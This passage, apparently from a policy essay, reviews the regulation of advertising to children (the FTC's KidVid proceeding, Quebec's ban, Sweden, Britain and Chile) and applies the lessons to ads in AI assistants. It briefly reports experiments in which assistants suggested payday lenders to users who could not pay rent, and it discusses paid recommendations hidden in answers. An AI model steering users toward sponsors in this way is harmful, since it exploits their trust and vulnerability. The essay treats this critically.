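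The industries opposing the rule raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy makers joined broadcasters, as did cigarette companies, which feared they would be next. Westen thinks the FTC should have proposed its remedies one at a time, because putting them all in one document united everyone who disliked any of them.

Trade associations also tried to remove Pertschuk from the case. They argued that his 1977 speech showed he had already made up his mind, and in November 1978 a federal judge agreed. The D.C. Circuit reversed in December 1979. The judges held that someone making a general rule, unlike someone judging a particular company, may start with opinions about it. To disqualify him, his opponents needed clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, according to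 Westen, which left only four commissioners to vote.

Congress then let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly closed the agency in the spring of 1980. The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of that year barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule in the KidVid proceeding or any substantially similar one. The FTC could still have tried to justify a rule by arguing that the advertising was deceptive.

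Beales blames this reaction mainly on a proposal that people saw as a gross overreach. In an interview with The Capitol Forum, the legal scholar Luke Herrine disputes the common story about KidVid and the FTC's use of unfairness. He says that story relies heavily on Beales. Pertschuk's lecture gives some reason to doubt that KidVid explains the whole reaction, because funeral directors, used-car dealers and encyclopedia sellers were lobbying Congress about other FTC actions at the same time.

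In March 1981, after Ronald Reagan became president, the staff recommended ending the proceeding. They concluded that children aged 6 and under can't understand or evaluate the persuasive message of advertising, and called advertising to children "a legitimate cause for public concern". But they found no workable remedy, and the commissioners closed the case that autumn. Westen says the reasons were mainly political. In his favor, the proposal no longer had the votes by then, but the practical problems would have troubled a friendlier commission too.

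### Why the ban on advertising to the youngest was unworkable

A television station shows the same commercial to everyone watching, so to keep advertising away from young children, the FTC had to choose which programmes its rule would cover. The staff considered choosing them by the share of each programme's audience aged 2 to 6.

If the ban had applied only where young children made up at least 50% of the audience, or even 30%, it would have covered just one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. At 20% it would have covered 24 programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, but young children did only 13% of their viewing at those times. Westen says that children saw at least 20,000 commercials a year. If they saw them at a steady rate, removing every commercial from weekend mornings would have spared a young child about 2,600 of those 20,000. In a programme that only just reached the 20%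 threshold, 80% of the viewers would have been too old for the ban's rationale to apply to them.

The underlying problem is that a programme can have a high share of young children in its audience without reaching very many of them. Here are two invented programmes:

| Programme | Viewers | Share aged 2 to 6 | Number aged 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday cartoon | 2 million | 25% | 500,000 |
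| Evening comedy | 20 million | 5% | 1 million |

A 20% threshold bans commercials during the cartoon but allows them during the comedy, which reaches twice as many young children. A 5% threshold bans them during both, but the comedy then loses all its advertising revenue to protect the one viewer in twenty who is a young child. Westen says the most popular programme among young children really was a comedy, *I Love Lucy*.

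The staff also considered banning commercials or programmes aimed at young children, regardless of who was watching. This wouldn't have worked either, because what appealed to young children also appealed to older ones. Labels couldn't solve the problem, since children who don't understand advertising won't understand a label about it.

An audience threshold would probably achieve more today. According to the FTC, in 2004 children got about a third of their exposure to television advertising from programmes whose audiences were at least half children, and less than 5% on Saturday mornings. A ban at the 50% threshold would still have left about two-thirds of their exposure in place. These figures include older children, so they don't show how well a rule for the under-7s would work.

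### The tests for unfairness and deception

The 1980 Act left the FTC with its general power to stop unfair or deceptive practices, and the agency soon had to explain what it took both words to mean. In December 1980 the FTC (1980) told two senators that it would call a practice unfair because of the injury it caused consumers only if the injury met three conditions:

- It is substantial.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.
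- Consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided it.

A small harm to many people can count as substantial. The FTC had also considered whether a practice was immoral, but said it would no longer treat that as a separate test. Congress wrote the three conditions into law in 1994. In a 2003 paper on the FTC's website, Beales says the agency almost entirely avoided using its unfairness authority in the 1990s.

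The conditions explain why some cases about children succeeded where KidVid failed. In the early 1990s, television commercials encouraged children to phone characters such as Santa Claus and Popeye, typically at $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each additional minute. A ten-minute call added $6.05 to the parents' phone bill, a small sum that became large across thousands of families. The benefit was a phone conversation with a character, and the FTC argued that parents had no way to refuse or control the charges. A cereal commercial is a harder case because a parent can refuse to buy the cereal.

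The FTC (1983) defined deception in a letter to a congressman, over the dissent of two commissioners, including Pertschuk. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled, but a practice isn't deceptive just because a few people misunderstand it in an unusual way. For example, a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few people think it comes from Denmark.

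If a company aims its advertising at children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would reasonably understand it. Beales describes a commercial in which a ballerina doll appeared to spin on one toe by itself. An adult might suspect a camera trick, but a child would expect the doll to do it at home.

The FTC also looks at the overall impression an advertisement makes. Small print may not correct a misleading headline, and a seller who gets a customer's attention by deception may have broken the law even if he tells the truth before the sale. The FTC can treat an opinion as deceptive too if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis.

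### The Children's Television Act

Congress returned to the subject with the Children's Television Act of 1990. The U.S. House of Representatives had held a hearing in 1989 on an earlier version of the bill, which was meant to restore limits on advertising during children's programmes. The Act allows 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. The limits apply to programmes for children aged 12 and under, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, enforces them.

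This approach avoids KidVid's practical problems. The FCC doesn't have to measure how many 5-year-olds are watching or decide whether raisins count as sweets. But the limits don't help a child understand the commercials that remain, and they don't cover programmes like *I Love Lucy* that children watch along with adults.

Under a related FCC rule, if a commercial for a product appears during a programme based on that product, the whole programme counts as advertising, which puts it far over the limit. In late 2018 a commercial for a Hot Wheels garage ran 11 times during episodes of the cartoon *Team Hot Wheels*, according to Kidscreen's *19 companies fined US$3.3 million for kids ad violations*. Sinclair, the broadcaster with the most stations involved, blamed a miscommunication.

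TV Technology's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations* reports that the FCC proposed the fines in 2022 and confirmed them in 2024, including $2,652,000 against Sinclair. In 2025 the FCC settled with Sinclair for $500,000, less than a fifth of the original fine, in an agreement that also covered other matters (FCC, 2025). The case had taken more than six years. Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000* (2025) notes that Brendan Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, had dissented from the 2024 fine because it counted each showing of the commercial as a separate violation.

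An earlier case involved more commercials and a smaller penalty for each. Next TV's *Kids’ Ads Cost Nick, ABC Family $1.5M* reports that the children's channel Nickelodeon broke the limits 591 times in less than a year. Its owner, Viacom, paid $1 million, or about $1,700 per violation. CBS News' *Viacom, Disney Settle With FCC* calls the combined settlement with Viacom and Disney the largest the FCC had negotiated for such violations. The FCC found the first of Nickelodeon's violations in a routine audit, which was possible because anyone can record a television channel and time the commercials.

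The Act also applies only to television. A legal briefing, *Children’s Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (2024), mentions a YouTube star who promotes his own chocolate bar in his videos. On broadcast television, the same promotion would lead to a fine.

### Which reasons apply to adults

The deception argument applies to adults only when they don't recognise the advertising or when it misleads them about the product. A labelled box under a ChatGPT answer doesn't mislead an ordinary adult about who is paying, but a paid recommendation inside the answer easily could. In a study by Amazeen and Wojdynski, fewer than one in ten adults recognised a labelled article as advertising.

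Under the FTC's test, the missing fact must also be likely to affect people's choices. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that sponsorship matters to some buyers, since fewer people kept their book once they learned which books were sponsored.

This argument is stronger when the persuader is also the adviser. The actor in the white coat relied on viewers' trust in doctors, whereas an assistant earns a user's trust by helping with things like her tax return and her daughter's cough. When it then recommends a tent, she has good reason to think it is helping her again. Westen similarly contrasts kindergarten, which exists for the child's benefit, with children's television, which he thinks exists for the sponsors'. An assistant with paid recommendations in its answers would combine the two, because it would help users while also promoting sponsors' products.

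Adults, unlike young children, can also understand a label that identifies an ad. A rule for adults could therefore start with disclosure, which was useless for the children at issue in KidVid. It might have to go further, since labels did little to reduce sponsored choices in the e-book experiment.

The argument about exploiting weakness needs more adjustment. Young children are inexperienced as a group and grow out of it, while adults become vulnerable at particular times, such as after a diagnosis or a gambling loss. The FTC's 1980 statement covers some of these cases, giving the example of a seller who promotes fraudulent cures to cancer patients. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, some assistants came fairly close to this by suggesting payday lenders to people who couldn't pay the rent. A television commercial for loans reaches such people by chance, but a user may tell an assistant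 about the unpaid rent just before it recommends a lender. This argument, too, is therefore stronger against an adviser than against a commercial.

The condition that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury is harder to meet for adults in general, because they can pay for an assistant without advertising, switch to a rival or turn off the advertisements on ChatGPT's free plan. But they can't choose sensibly among these options if they don't know that the answers favour sponsors.

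The benefits of advertising count as well, but each practice should be credited only with the benefits it adds. Suppose labelled advertisements earn a company $1.70 a year per user, and slanting its answers towards sponsors would earn another 30 cents. If the slanted answers led each user to waste $2 a year, they would cost users far more than the 30 cents they added to the budget for the free service. The company couldn't defend them by pointing to the $1.70, which it would earn anyway.

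The argument about family conflict depends on there being a child and a parent, so it mostly doesn't apply to AI assistants. A similar argument could apply to shopping agents, because a seller who writes a product description to win over an agent is persuading one party to ask another for money. An agent is unlikely, however, to throw a tantrum if the user refuses.

The health argument depends on the product rather than the customer's age. Congress banned cigarette advertising on American radio and television for adults as well as children. But adults can reasonably say that they are entitled to take risks and to hear about legal products, and a 6-year-old can't make that argument. Evidence of advertising's effects should be easier to get than it was in the 1970s, because a company could show a promotion to a random half of its users and compare what the two halves buy. Outsiders would need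 the company's cooperation to see the result.

The "national nanny" charge is also stronger when the people being protected are adults spending their own money. OpenAI's argument that advertising pays for wide access is a version of the funding reply. It supports allowing advertisements that users can recognise, but it doesn't justify hiding them. Telling adults to look after themselves also assumes they can tell when someone is selling to them.

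KidVid failed because protecting a million children from a television commercial could mean removing it from 20 million screens. This is much less of a problem for assistants. OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's advertisements separately for each conversation, so it can leave them out for one user without affecting anyone else. It already tries to do this for users under 18, though it will sometimes misjudge a user's age.

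KidVid's problem with definitions is more likely to recur. The FTC's staff couldn't say which foods were bad enough for teeth to fall under the rule, and a regulator of AI assistants would have to say when a sentence about a tent is an advertisement. It could start by asking whether the tent's maker paid for the sentence, but that test would miss a company that takes no money for any particular answer and keeps whichever version of its model brings in the most advertising revenue.

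## What happened where advertising to children was banned or limited

Quebec's ban on advertising to children took effect in April 1980, while the FTC was still pursuing KidVid. Sweden, Britain and Chile have since restricted such advertising in different ways. These cases give some idea of whether restrictions can reduce the number of advertisements children see, and whether families then buy less of the advertised products.

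### Quebec's ban on all advertising to under-13s

Quebec prohibits commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 in any medium. The Office de la protection du consommateur, which enforces the ban, explains in a 2025 submission, *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans*, that the ban applies even to products that are good for children, so a commercial for spring water can break the law. A company's logo or mascot also counts as advertising. Children's magazines, announcements of children's shows, shop windows and packaging are exempt under certain conditions.

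To decide whether an advertisement is aimed at children, the Office considers the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears. In the early years it also used audience limits, according to *The effects of Quebec's legislation prohibiting advertising intended for children*, a 1985 report by the Federal-Provincial Committee on Advertising Intended for Children. A commercial intended mainly for children couldn't run if children aged 2 to 11 made up 5% or more of a programme's audience. A commercial for both adults and children could run only if that share was below 15%. Programmes above that limit could carry only commercials for adults that contained nothing to interest children in the product.

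This approach avoids many of the problems that defeated KidVid, because a popular comedy that young children watched could still show commercials for cars and washing powder and would lose only those that appealed to children.

But the Office had to judge what appeals to children, and some of its decisions look odd. It rejected a yogurt campaign because the maker, Delisle, wouldn't take its name off the pots. In 1984 McDonald's couldn't show a commercial in which Ronald McDonald told children to wear seat belts.

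### Why Canada's Supreme Court upheld the ban

Irwin Toy asked the courts to strike down Quebec's ban. The head of a production company that made its commercials said that advertising there now cost Irwin six times as much and was a tenth as effective, because the commercials had to address parents.

In *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec's ban restricted freedom of expression, which in Canada covers advertising. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits on this freedom, so Quebec had to show that the ban served an important purpose and restricted expression no more than that purpose required. Three of the five judges upheld the ban, accepting that protecting children from manipulation was important enough and that Quebec had reasonable evidence that only a ban would achieve it.

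The majority acknowledged that milder rules could have achieved a more modest goal, but refused to require legislatures to "choose the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups." The other two judges thought the ban went too far.

The court's evidence included the 1981 report in which the FTC's staff recommended ending the KidVid rulemaking. The judges could use the report's findings about young children without accepting that no remedy was workable, because Quebec already had one in operation. The findings covered children only up to age 6, while Quebec's law protects children up to 12. The majority required the province only to draw the line reasonably, not to prove that every 12-year-old needs protection.

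### What Quebec's children saw

Nobody counted the advertisements children saw before and after Quebec's ban. The Federal-Provincial Committee on Advertising Intended for Children was confident that Quebec stations no longer bombarded them with invitations to buy. American stations still did, and Montreal homes could receive them. Between 1979 and 1983, American stations' share of Montreal children's viewing time rose from 9% to 20%. Children were watching less television overall, so their time on American stations roughly doubled.

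Most of this increase must have come from English-speaking children. French-speaking children in Montreal spent 7% of their viewing time on American stations in 1981 and 6% in 1984. The ban therefore protected French-speaking children much better, which later gave researchers two groups to compare.

Montreal's stations also broadcast fewer hours of children's programmes. Their total fell from 64 hours a week in 1979 to 48 in 1983, while Toronto's stations increased theirs by 19%. Montreal's two private stations cut theirs by about half. The ban may explain only part of this decline. A second study, which covered 1977 to 1983, found that the two private Montreal stations had cut their children's programmes by 39% and 45%, but that a private station in Toronto, where there was no ban, had also made a 28% cut.

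The private stations replaced children's programmes with family ones and apparently lost no revenue overall. Public broadcasters, which showed no advertisements during children's programmes, gained young viewers. One of the programmes that attracted them, *Passe-partout*, cost $40,000 per half hour, twice as much as a popular family show on a private station. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument that advertising pays for access, because private stations offered children less once the advertising money was gone, and someone else had to pay for the alternative.

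### Whether Quebec's families bought less

An advertisers' association gave the committee sales figures adjusted for population. From 1979 to 1983, sales of instant soft drinks fell by 13% in Quebec and rose by 4% in Canada as a whole. Sales of presweetened cereals rose by 17% in Quebec and fell by 1% in Canada, which the advertisers couldn't explain. In 1983 Quebecers also bought 35% less chocolate per person than Canadians in general, but without figures for 1979 this could be a long-standing difference in taste.

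In 1990 the marketing researcher Marvin Goldberg compared English- and French-speaking children in Montreal. The English-speaking children watched more American children's television, recognised more of the toys on sale, and had more children's cereals at home. Within each group, too, children who watched more American children's television had more of these cereals at home, which a difference in taste between the groups would not explain. The rise in Quebec's cereal sales doesn't contradict this, because sales could have risen even more without the ban.

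In a 2011 study of fast food, Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis used surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992. They expected Quebec's ban on advertising to children to have the most effect on French-speaking families with children in the province, so they compared these families with households without children, English-speaking households, and households in neighbouring Ontario. Economists call this a triple difference. The figures below are invented.

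| Households | With children: bought fast food this week | Without children: bought fast food this week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking, Quebec | 38% | 36% | 2 points |
| English-speaking, Quebec | 44% | 37% | 7 points |
| French-speaking, Ontario | 42% | 36% | 6 points |
| English-speaking, Ontario | 45% | 38% | 7 points |

In Quebec, which bans advertising to children, having children raises fast-food buying by 5 points less among French speakers than among English speakers. In Ontario, which has no such ban, the gap is 1 point. The 4-point difference is the estimated effect of the ban. This comparison accounts for differences between the provinces, between the language groups, and between households with and without children, but not for anything else that affected only French-speaking families with children in Quebec, such as a local fashion for eating at home.

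Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban reduced a family's chance of buying fast food in a given week by 13%. Families that did buy it spent about as much as before. This is the best evidence that the ban changed what people bought, but it has a serious weakness. The surveys began four years after the ban, so they can't show whether the difference already existed in 1979.

Quebec's ban hasn't prevented childhood obesity. *Marketing to Children Ban Lessons Learned from Quebec's Experience* (2021), by the Quebec Coalition on Weight-Related Problems, reports that more than one in five Quebecers aged 2 to 17 is overweight. But food advertising is only one of many influences on weight, and the figure doesn't measure how many would be overweight without the ban.

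### How Quebec enforces the ban now

The Office acts on complaints from the public and campaign groups, and can open cases itself. It can warn a company, publish a notice about it for three years, seek an injunction or prosecute. The fines have not been much of a deterrent. In 2009 Saputo, a large food company, had to pay $44,000 for promoting its Igor muffins in daycare centres. Quebec increased its penalties in January 2025, and a company can now be fined up to $175,000 or, in some situations, 5% of its worldwide turnover.

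Violations have become harder to detect. The Office de la protection du consommateur points out that two people watching the same television programme usually see the same commercials, while two people on the same web page may see different ads. Two people using ChatGPT may also see different ads. The ban applies to foreign companies that advertise to people in Quebec, but they can refuse to hand over evidence.

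*Examining differences in exposure to digital marketing of unhealthy foods* notes that earlier studies of digital food marketing to children covered Ontario but not Quebec. Advertising spending is easier to track than what children see online. *Advertising expenditures on child-targeted food and beverage products in two policy environments* found that companies spent heavily across Canada to advertise unhealthy products of the kind marketed to children. Quebec's law allows companies to advertise such products to parents, so the spending can't show how many advertisements reached children.

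### Sweden and the channel from London

Sweden bans advertising to children only on television. A 1996 law, given in English in *Ban on Advertising to Children*, prohibits commercials that aim to capture the attention of children under 12. It also prohibits advertisements immediately before or after programmes made mainly for children under 12. The Consumer Ombudsman, a government official, takes violations to the Market Court, a special court.

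In one such case, the Swedish subsidiary of the Italian publisher De Agostini advertised its magazine about dinosaurs on TV4, a Swedish channel, and on TV3, which broadcast to Sweden by satellite from England. Under a European directive called Television without Frontiers, each channel answered to the regulator of the country where it was based, so that it could broadcast across Europe without having to satisfy regulators in every country it reached. The British regulator had approved the commercial.

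The Market Court asked the European Court of Justice whether Sweden could apply its ban anyway. Kabel (1997) explains in *Court of Justice of the EC* that the directive had its own rules to protect minors from television advertising, so Sweden couldn't impose a second set on a channel from another member state. Sweden could still apply its ban to TV4, and it could apply its general law against misleading advertising to foreign channels as long as it didn't stop them from broadcasting into Sweden.

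*The Market Court's Judgement in the De Agostini-Case concerning TV-Advertising* (Hillerström, 1999) describes the court's ruling of November 1998 on a dinosaur commercial. The court found that Sweden's ban on advertising to children covered the commercial on TV4 but not on TV3, a foreign broadcaster that was showing it to a Swedish audience. It then prohibited the commercial as misleading under the ordinary law of deception, which did apply to TV3.

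Norway also had trouble enforcing its ban on advertising to children on TV3. According to the legal journal IRIS, the Norwegian Consumer Ombudsman asked Lego and Mattel to stop showing commercials on the channel. The EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway, held that the ban didn't bind the two companies.

The effect of Sweden's ban is hard to measure. Sweden introduced it at the start of the 1990s, as it opened ordinary broadcast television to commercials, so there was no earlier period of children's advertising on domestic channels to compare with. Researchers could compare children with and without satellite television, but families who paid for satellite television may have bought more toys anyway.

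### Britain's limits on unhealthy food

In April 2007 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began phasing out television advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar in and around children's programmes. The rules eventually covered all children under 16, and from January 2009 children's channels could not carry these advertisements at all.

The rules covered programmes made for a general audience only if they appealed particularly to children, meaning that children's share of the audience was at least a fifth higher than their share of the population. If children made up 16% of the population, the threshold would be about 19% of the audience. A Saturday-night talent show whose audience was 15% children could therefore carry an unlimited number of burger commercials. The FTC's staff had run into the same gap with *I Love Lucy*.

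In 2010 Ofcom reported that children had seen 37% fewer advertisements for unhealthy food in 2009 than in 2005. The fall was 52% for children aged 4 to 9 and 22% for those aged 10 to 15, who watch more adult programmes.

Jean Adams and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in 2012. They used viewing data to compare all the television advertising shown in one English region during a week before the restrictions began and a week after they were fully in force. Unhealthy food made up about the same share of the advertising that children watched in both weeks. Among viewers of all ages, the odds that a minute of advertising was for unhealthy food rose by 54%.

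Both findings can be true, because Ofcom counted the advertisements for unhealthy food that children saw, while Adams and colleagues measured their share of all advertisements seen. Suppose a child sees 200 advertisements a week, 20 of them for unhealthy food. A few years later she watches less commercial television and sees 130, 13 of them for unhealthy food. The number for unhealthy food has fallen by 35%, but the share is still 10%. The number is what matters to the child, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to the rules.

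The two studies also covered different periods. Ofcom started from 2005, so its figure includes any reduction that companies made before the rules began. Adams and colleagues started in late 2006 and used only two weeks of data, which may not have been typical. Neither study had a comparison group, since the rules applied to the whole country.

Adams and colleagues found that broadcasters had obeyed the restrictions almost perfectly, so stricter enforcement would have achieved little. The remaining advertisements were legal, and many appeared in programmes that children watched with adults.

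### The wider British limits of January 2026

Since 5 January 2026, the British government has banned television advertisements for less healthy food between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., whoever the programme is for. Companies also can't pay to advertise such food online at any hour. The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body, handles complaints, with Ofcom as the backstop regulator. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt.

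Brand advertising is also allowed. A burger chain can show its logo, its restaurants and happy families at seven in the evening, as long as the advertisement doesn't identify a particular less healthy product. In Quebec, by contrast, the logo alone counts as advertising, as Delisle discovered.

The exemption could matter a good deal. At a conference in 2025, Emma Boyland and colleagues at the University of Liverpool presented an experiment with 240 children aged 7 to 15. After five minutes of advertisements for unhealthy food, the children ate about 130 more calories that day than after advertisements for other things. Advertisements that showed only a brand increased how much the children ate by as much as those that showed food. This fits the earlier Liverpool study of Gary Lineker and crisps.

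Using a model built before the new limits began, the government forecast that they would eventually prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity. Eleven months is too short to test that forecast. Children's exposure to the advertisements should change sooner than obesity rates, but many large advertisers started complying voluntarily in October 2025, so comparing December with January would miss most of the effect. A fair evaluation needs a baseline from before October 2025. It should also count brand advertisements, since companies may replace advertisements for a burger with advertisements for the restaurant that sells it.

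### Chile's labels, advertising limits and school rules

In June 2016 Chile introduced three measures under one law. Packaged foods high in calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat had to carry black warning labels shaped like stop signs. Schools could no longer sell these foods, and companies could no longer market them to children under 14. The marketing ban covered cartoon characters, free toys, and advertisements during programmes where more than 20% of the audience was under 14. The Ministry of Health enforces the law.

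Francesca Dillman Carpentier and colleagues found that exposure to television advertisements for the labelled foods fell in the first year by 44% among preschool children and 58% among adolescents. Many of these advertisements still ran during general programmes. In June 2018, Chile banned them from television entirely between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. By 2019, children's exposure was 73% lower than before the law.

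Chile already had its labels and school rules when the second step took effect, so the additional fall probably came mostly from the daytime ban, although Chile also tightened its definition of unhealthy food that month. This suggests that a time-of-day rule can remove advertisements that an audience-based rule misses.

Families bought less of the labelled food as well. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues tracked a panel of households' purchases and compared them with a forecast based on what the households bought before the law. In the first phase, calories from labelled products were about 24% lower than forecast, but total calories were only 3.5% lower. Each person bought about 49 fewer calories a day from labelled products and 33 more from everything else, a net reduction of 16. Some of the unlabelled products were existing ones that manufacturers had changed just enough to avoid the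 label.

None of this shows how much the advertising limits contributed. A mother may have stopped buying a cereal because she noticed the black label, or because her son hadn't seen it on television and didn't ask for it. The manufacturer may also have cut the sugar, so that the same cereal no longer counts as high in sugar. All three changes began nationally at about the same time, so no part of Chile can serve as a comparison. The forecast could also be thrown off by anything else that changed what Chileans bought, such as prices or wages.

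Researchers could learn more by comparing how purchases changed after the 2018 daytime ban in households whose children had watched different amounts of television. If the advertising limits, and not just the labels, reduced purchases, the fall should have been larger in homes where children had been seeing the most advertisements.

### Which features went with real reductions

Covering the hours when children watch television with adults seems to have mattered most. Britain's first rules left these hours mostly open to the advertising and had disputed results, while the reductions measured in Chile grew after it closed them to the advertising. Protecting children only in AI products designed for them would be a similar mistake, because many children use the same chatbots as their parents.

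A broad ban also helps, though the evidence is more indirect. Quebec doesn't have to decide which foods are unhealthy, and a company can't get around the ban by advertising its mascot instead of its product. The FTC's staff might have avoided their argument about raisins with a rule like this. But a broad ban also blocks harmless messages, including the one about seat belts.

A rule also has to cover whoever supplies the advertising. Sweden's Ombudsman was willing to act, but the ban didn't cover TV3. English-speaking children in Montreal kept seeing American commercials no matter how carefully the Office checked local ones. An active enforcer is probably necessary, but these cases can't show how much difference one makes, because all four places had one.

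The evidence is strongest for exposure to advertising, weaker for purchases and weakest for health. Researchers can measure exposure directly, and in Chile it fell by 73%. The 13% estimate for purchases in Quebec depends on assumptions about families in 1979, and no study has isolated an effect of these restrictions on children's weight.

| Place and rule | Enforcer | Effect on advertisements seen | Effect on purchases or health | Strength of the evidence |
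|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1980: all products in all media, under 13 | Office de la protection du consommateur | No count from before the ban; American stations remained | Weekly chance of buying fast food 13% lower; fewer children's cereals in French-speaking homes | Moderate: good comparison groups, but no purchase surveys from before the ban |
| Sweden, early 1990s: television only, under 12 | Consumer Ombudsman and Market Court | Unknown; the ban doesn't apply to channels based in other EU countries | Unknown | Weak: no earlier period to compare |
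| Britain, 2007: unhealthy food around children's programmes, under 16 | Ofcom | Number down 37%, but share of advertising unchanged | Not covered by either exposure study | Moderate for exposure: detailed viewing data, no comparison group |
| Chile, 2016 and 2018: labelled food, under 14, then all daytime television | Ministry of Health | Down 73% among children by 2019 | Calories from labelled food down 24%, total calories down 3.5% | Good for exposure; weak on how much the advertising limits changed purchases |

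## How advertisers and platforms responded to restrictions

Even broad restrictions on advertising to children have gaps. Quebec's ban, for example, exempts packaging under certain conditions. Companies have used such gaps, written their own rules in the hope of avoiding stricter ones, redesigned products to comply with data law, and fought restrictions in legislatures and courts. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where industry took on a large part of regulating children's advertising after KidVid. An AI company facing limits on advertising could respond in the same ways, and OpenAI has already done some of these things for other reasons.

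### Rules that the industry wrote for itself

In the early 1970s American advertisers feared that the government would ban advertising to children. In 1974 they founded the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), according to *Responsible Child-Directed Marketing & Privacy for 50 Years*, a short history by BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs CARU. The unit, which the advertising industry pays for, looks for deceptive or inappropriate advertising to children under 13. It can't fine companies, but it can refer them to the FTC. In 2018 it referred the video app Musical.ly, now TikTok, which paid $5.7 million the next year for breaking the law on children's data. An industry body can evidently have some effect when a regulator is willing to take up its cases.

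CARU deals mostly with how companies advertise to children, not with how much sugar their products contain. By the 2000s, childhood obesity had made sugar the bigger issue. At an FTC workshop in 2005, Senator Tom Harkin warned food companies to act responsibly or face federal regulation. In November 2006, ten of them launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, a pledge to improve what they advertised to children.

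At first each company could set its own nutrition standard. Food Processing's *CARU, 10 food companies announce huge changes in marketing to children* describes commitments "tailored to the company's product portfolio", although they had to be consistent with scientific or government standards. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that in 2009, 98% of the food and drink ads from pledge companies that children saw during children's programmes were for products high in fat, sugar or sodium, which could still have met the companies' own standards.

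The companies later tightened the pledge. BBB National Programs' *CFBAI Core Principles, 8th Edition* (2026) explains that some had originally applied it only where children made up at least half of the audience. They lowered this threshold to 35% in 2010, and it is now 30%. Shared nutrition criteria replaced the companies' own at the end of 2013. But the pledge still doesn't cover packaging, so a company can put its cartoon mascot on a cereal box no matter how sugary the cereal is.

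### What a 99.4% compliance rate means

*Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative Annual Report 2024* (Range and Fentonmiller, 2025) reports that 99.4% of the participating companies' television commercials complied with the initiative's pledge. Both authors work for the organisation that runs the initiative. A commercial complies if the food meets the nutrition criteria or if children under 13 make up less than 30% of the programme's audience.

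Suppose a company runs 1,000 commercials, 990 of them in programmes with few children watching and 10 in children's programmes. If 6 of those 10 are for food that fails the criteria, the company still scores 99.4%. Most television commercials are also judged by the average audience for a whole block of airtime over a year, so the pledge may not cover a single show that many children watch.

Powell and colleagues instead counted the food ads that children saw, whoever the programme was for. They used ratings data from about 41,000 households. These are their figures for children aged 6 to 11, where a children's programme is one with an audience at least 35% of whom are aged 2 to 11:

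| Food ads seen per child per year | 2013 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's programmes, pledge companies | 1,293 | 27 | −98% |
| Children's programmes, other companies | 452 | 25 | −94% |
| Other programmes, pledge companies | 1,575 | 435 | −72% |
| Other programmes, other companies | 1,540 | 558 | −64% |

Children saw far fewer food ads in 2022, but still almost three a day. Almost all of these (95%) appeared outside children's programmes, where the pledge mostly doesn't apply. Lowering the audience threshold to 20% would have brought only 18% of the ads under the pledge. Of the ads for packaged food and drink, 68% were still for products high in fat, sugar or sodium.

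The table also makes it hard to credit the pledge with the improvement, because during children's programmes, ads from companies that hadn't signed fell almost as much as ads from those that had. A likely reason is that children were watching less television. The gap was wider among 2- to 5-year-olds, with a fall of 98% for companies that had signed and 87% for those that hadn't, so the pledge may have helped more in that age group.

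Range and Fentonmiller argue that children's exposure fell faster than their television viewing. They add that some publishers of children's content, such as SuperAwesome, apply the pledge's criteria to every advertiser. This could explain part of the fall among companies that hadn't signed, but Range and Fentonmiller don't estimate how much.

Companies also choose which of their approved products to advertise. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, found that more than half of the foods on the pledge's 2020 list were yogurts. In 2021, yogurt made up 2% of the food and drink ads children saw on children's channels, while cereal made up 43%. On a nutrition scale from 0 to 100, the approved foods that companies advertised had a median score of 47, and those they didn't advertise had a median of 72. British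 rules treat foods that score 62 or lower as too unhealthy to advertise to children.

In Canada, which has a similar pledge, the number of food ads per half-hour of children's programming rose from 1.6 in May 2013 to 2.6 in May 2016, according to *The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry's self-established uniform nutrition criteria*. Television may have carried more advertising of every kind by then. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* lists three American studies in which companies in the pledge did worse than other companies on some measure, such as the number of food ads children saw. This may be partly because the pledge attracted the companies that had advertised most to children. But *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults* reports that mandatory policies achieve meaningful reductions more often than voluntary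 ones.

AI companies already regulate themselves in a similar way. OpenAI, for example, has principles for ads in ChatGPT. AI companies don't yet have a compliance rate like the food industry's. If OpenAI announced that it had correctly labelled 99.9% of its ads, the figure could be accurate but exclude any paid recommendation that OpenAI didn't classify as an ad.

Campbell (1999), in *Self-Regulation and the Media*, concluded that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it, and listed measurable standards as one factor in whether it succeeds. A pledge to label ads would be easier to enforce than a pledge to keep answers independent, because anyone can check whether an ad has a label, while it is much harder to check whether an answer favours a sponsor.

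In May 2024 CARU announced that it would apply its guidelines to AI in advertising aimed at children, according to BBB National Programs (2024). Those guidelines do not protect adults, who see most of ChatGPT's ads.

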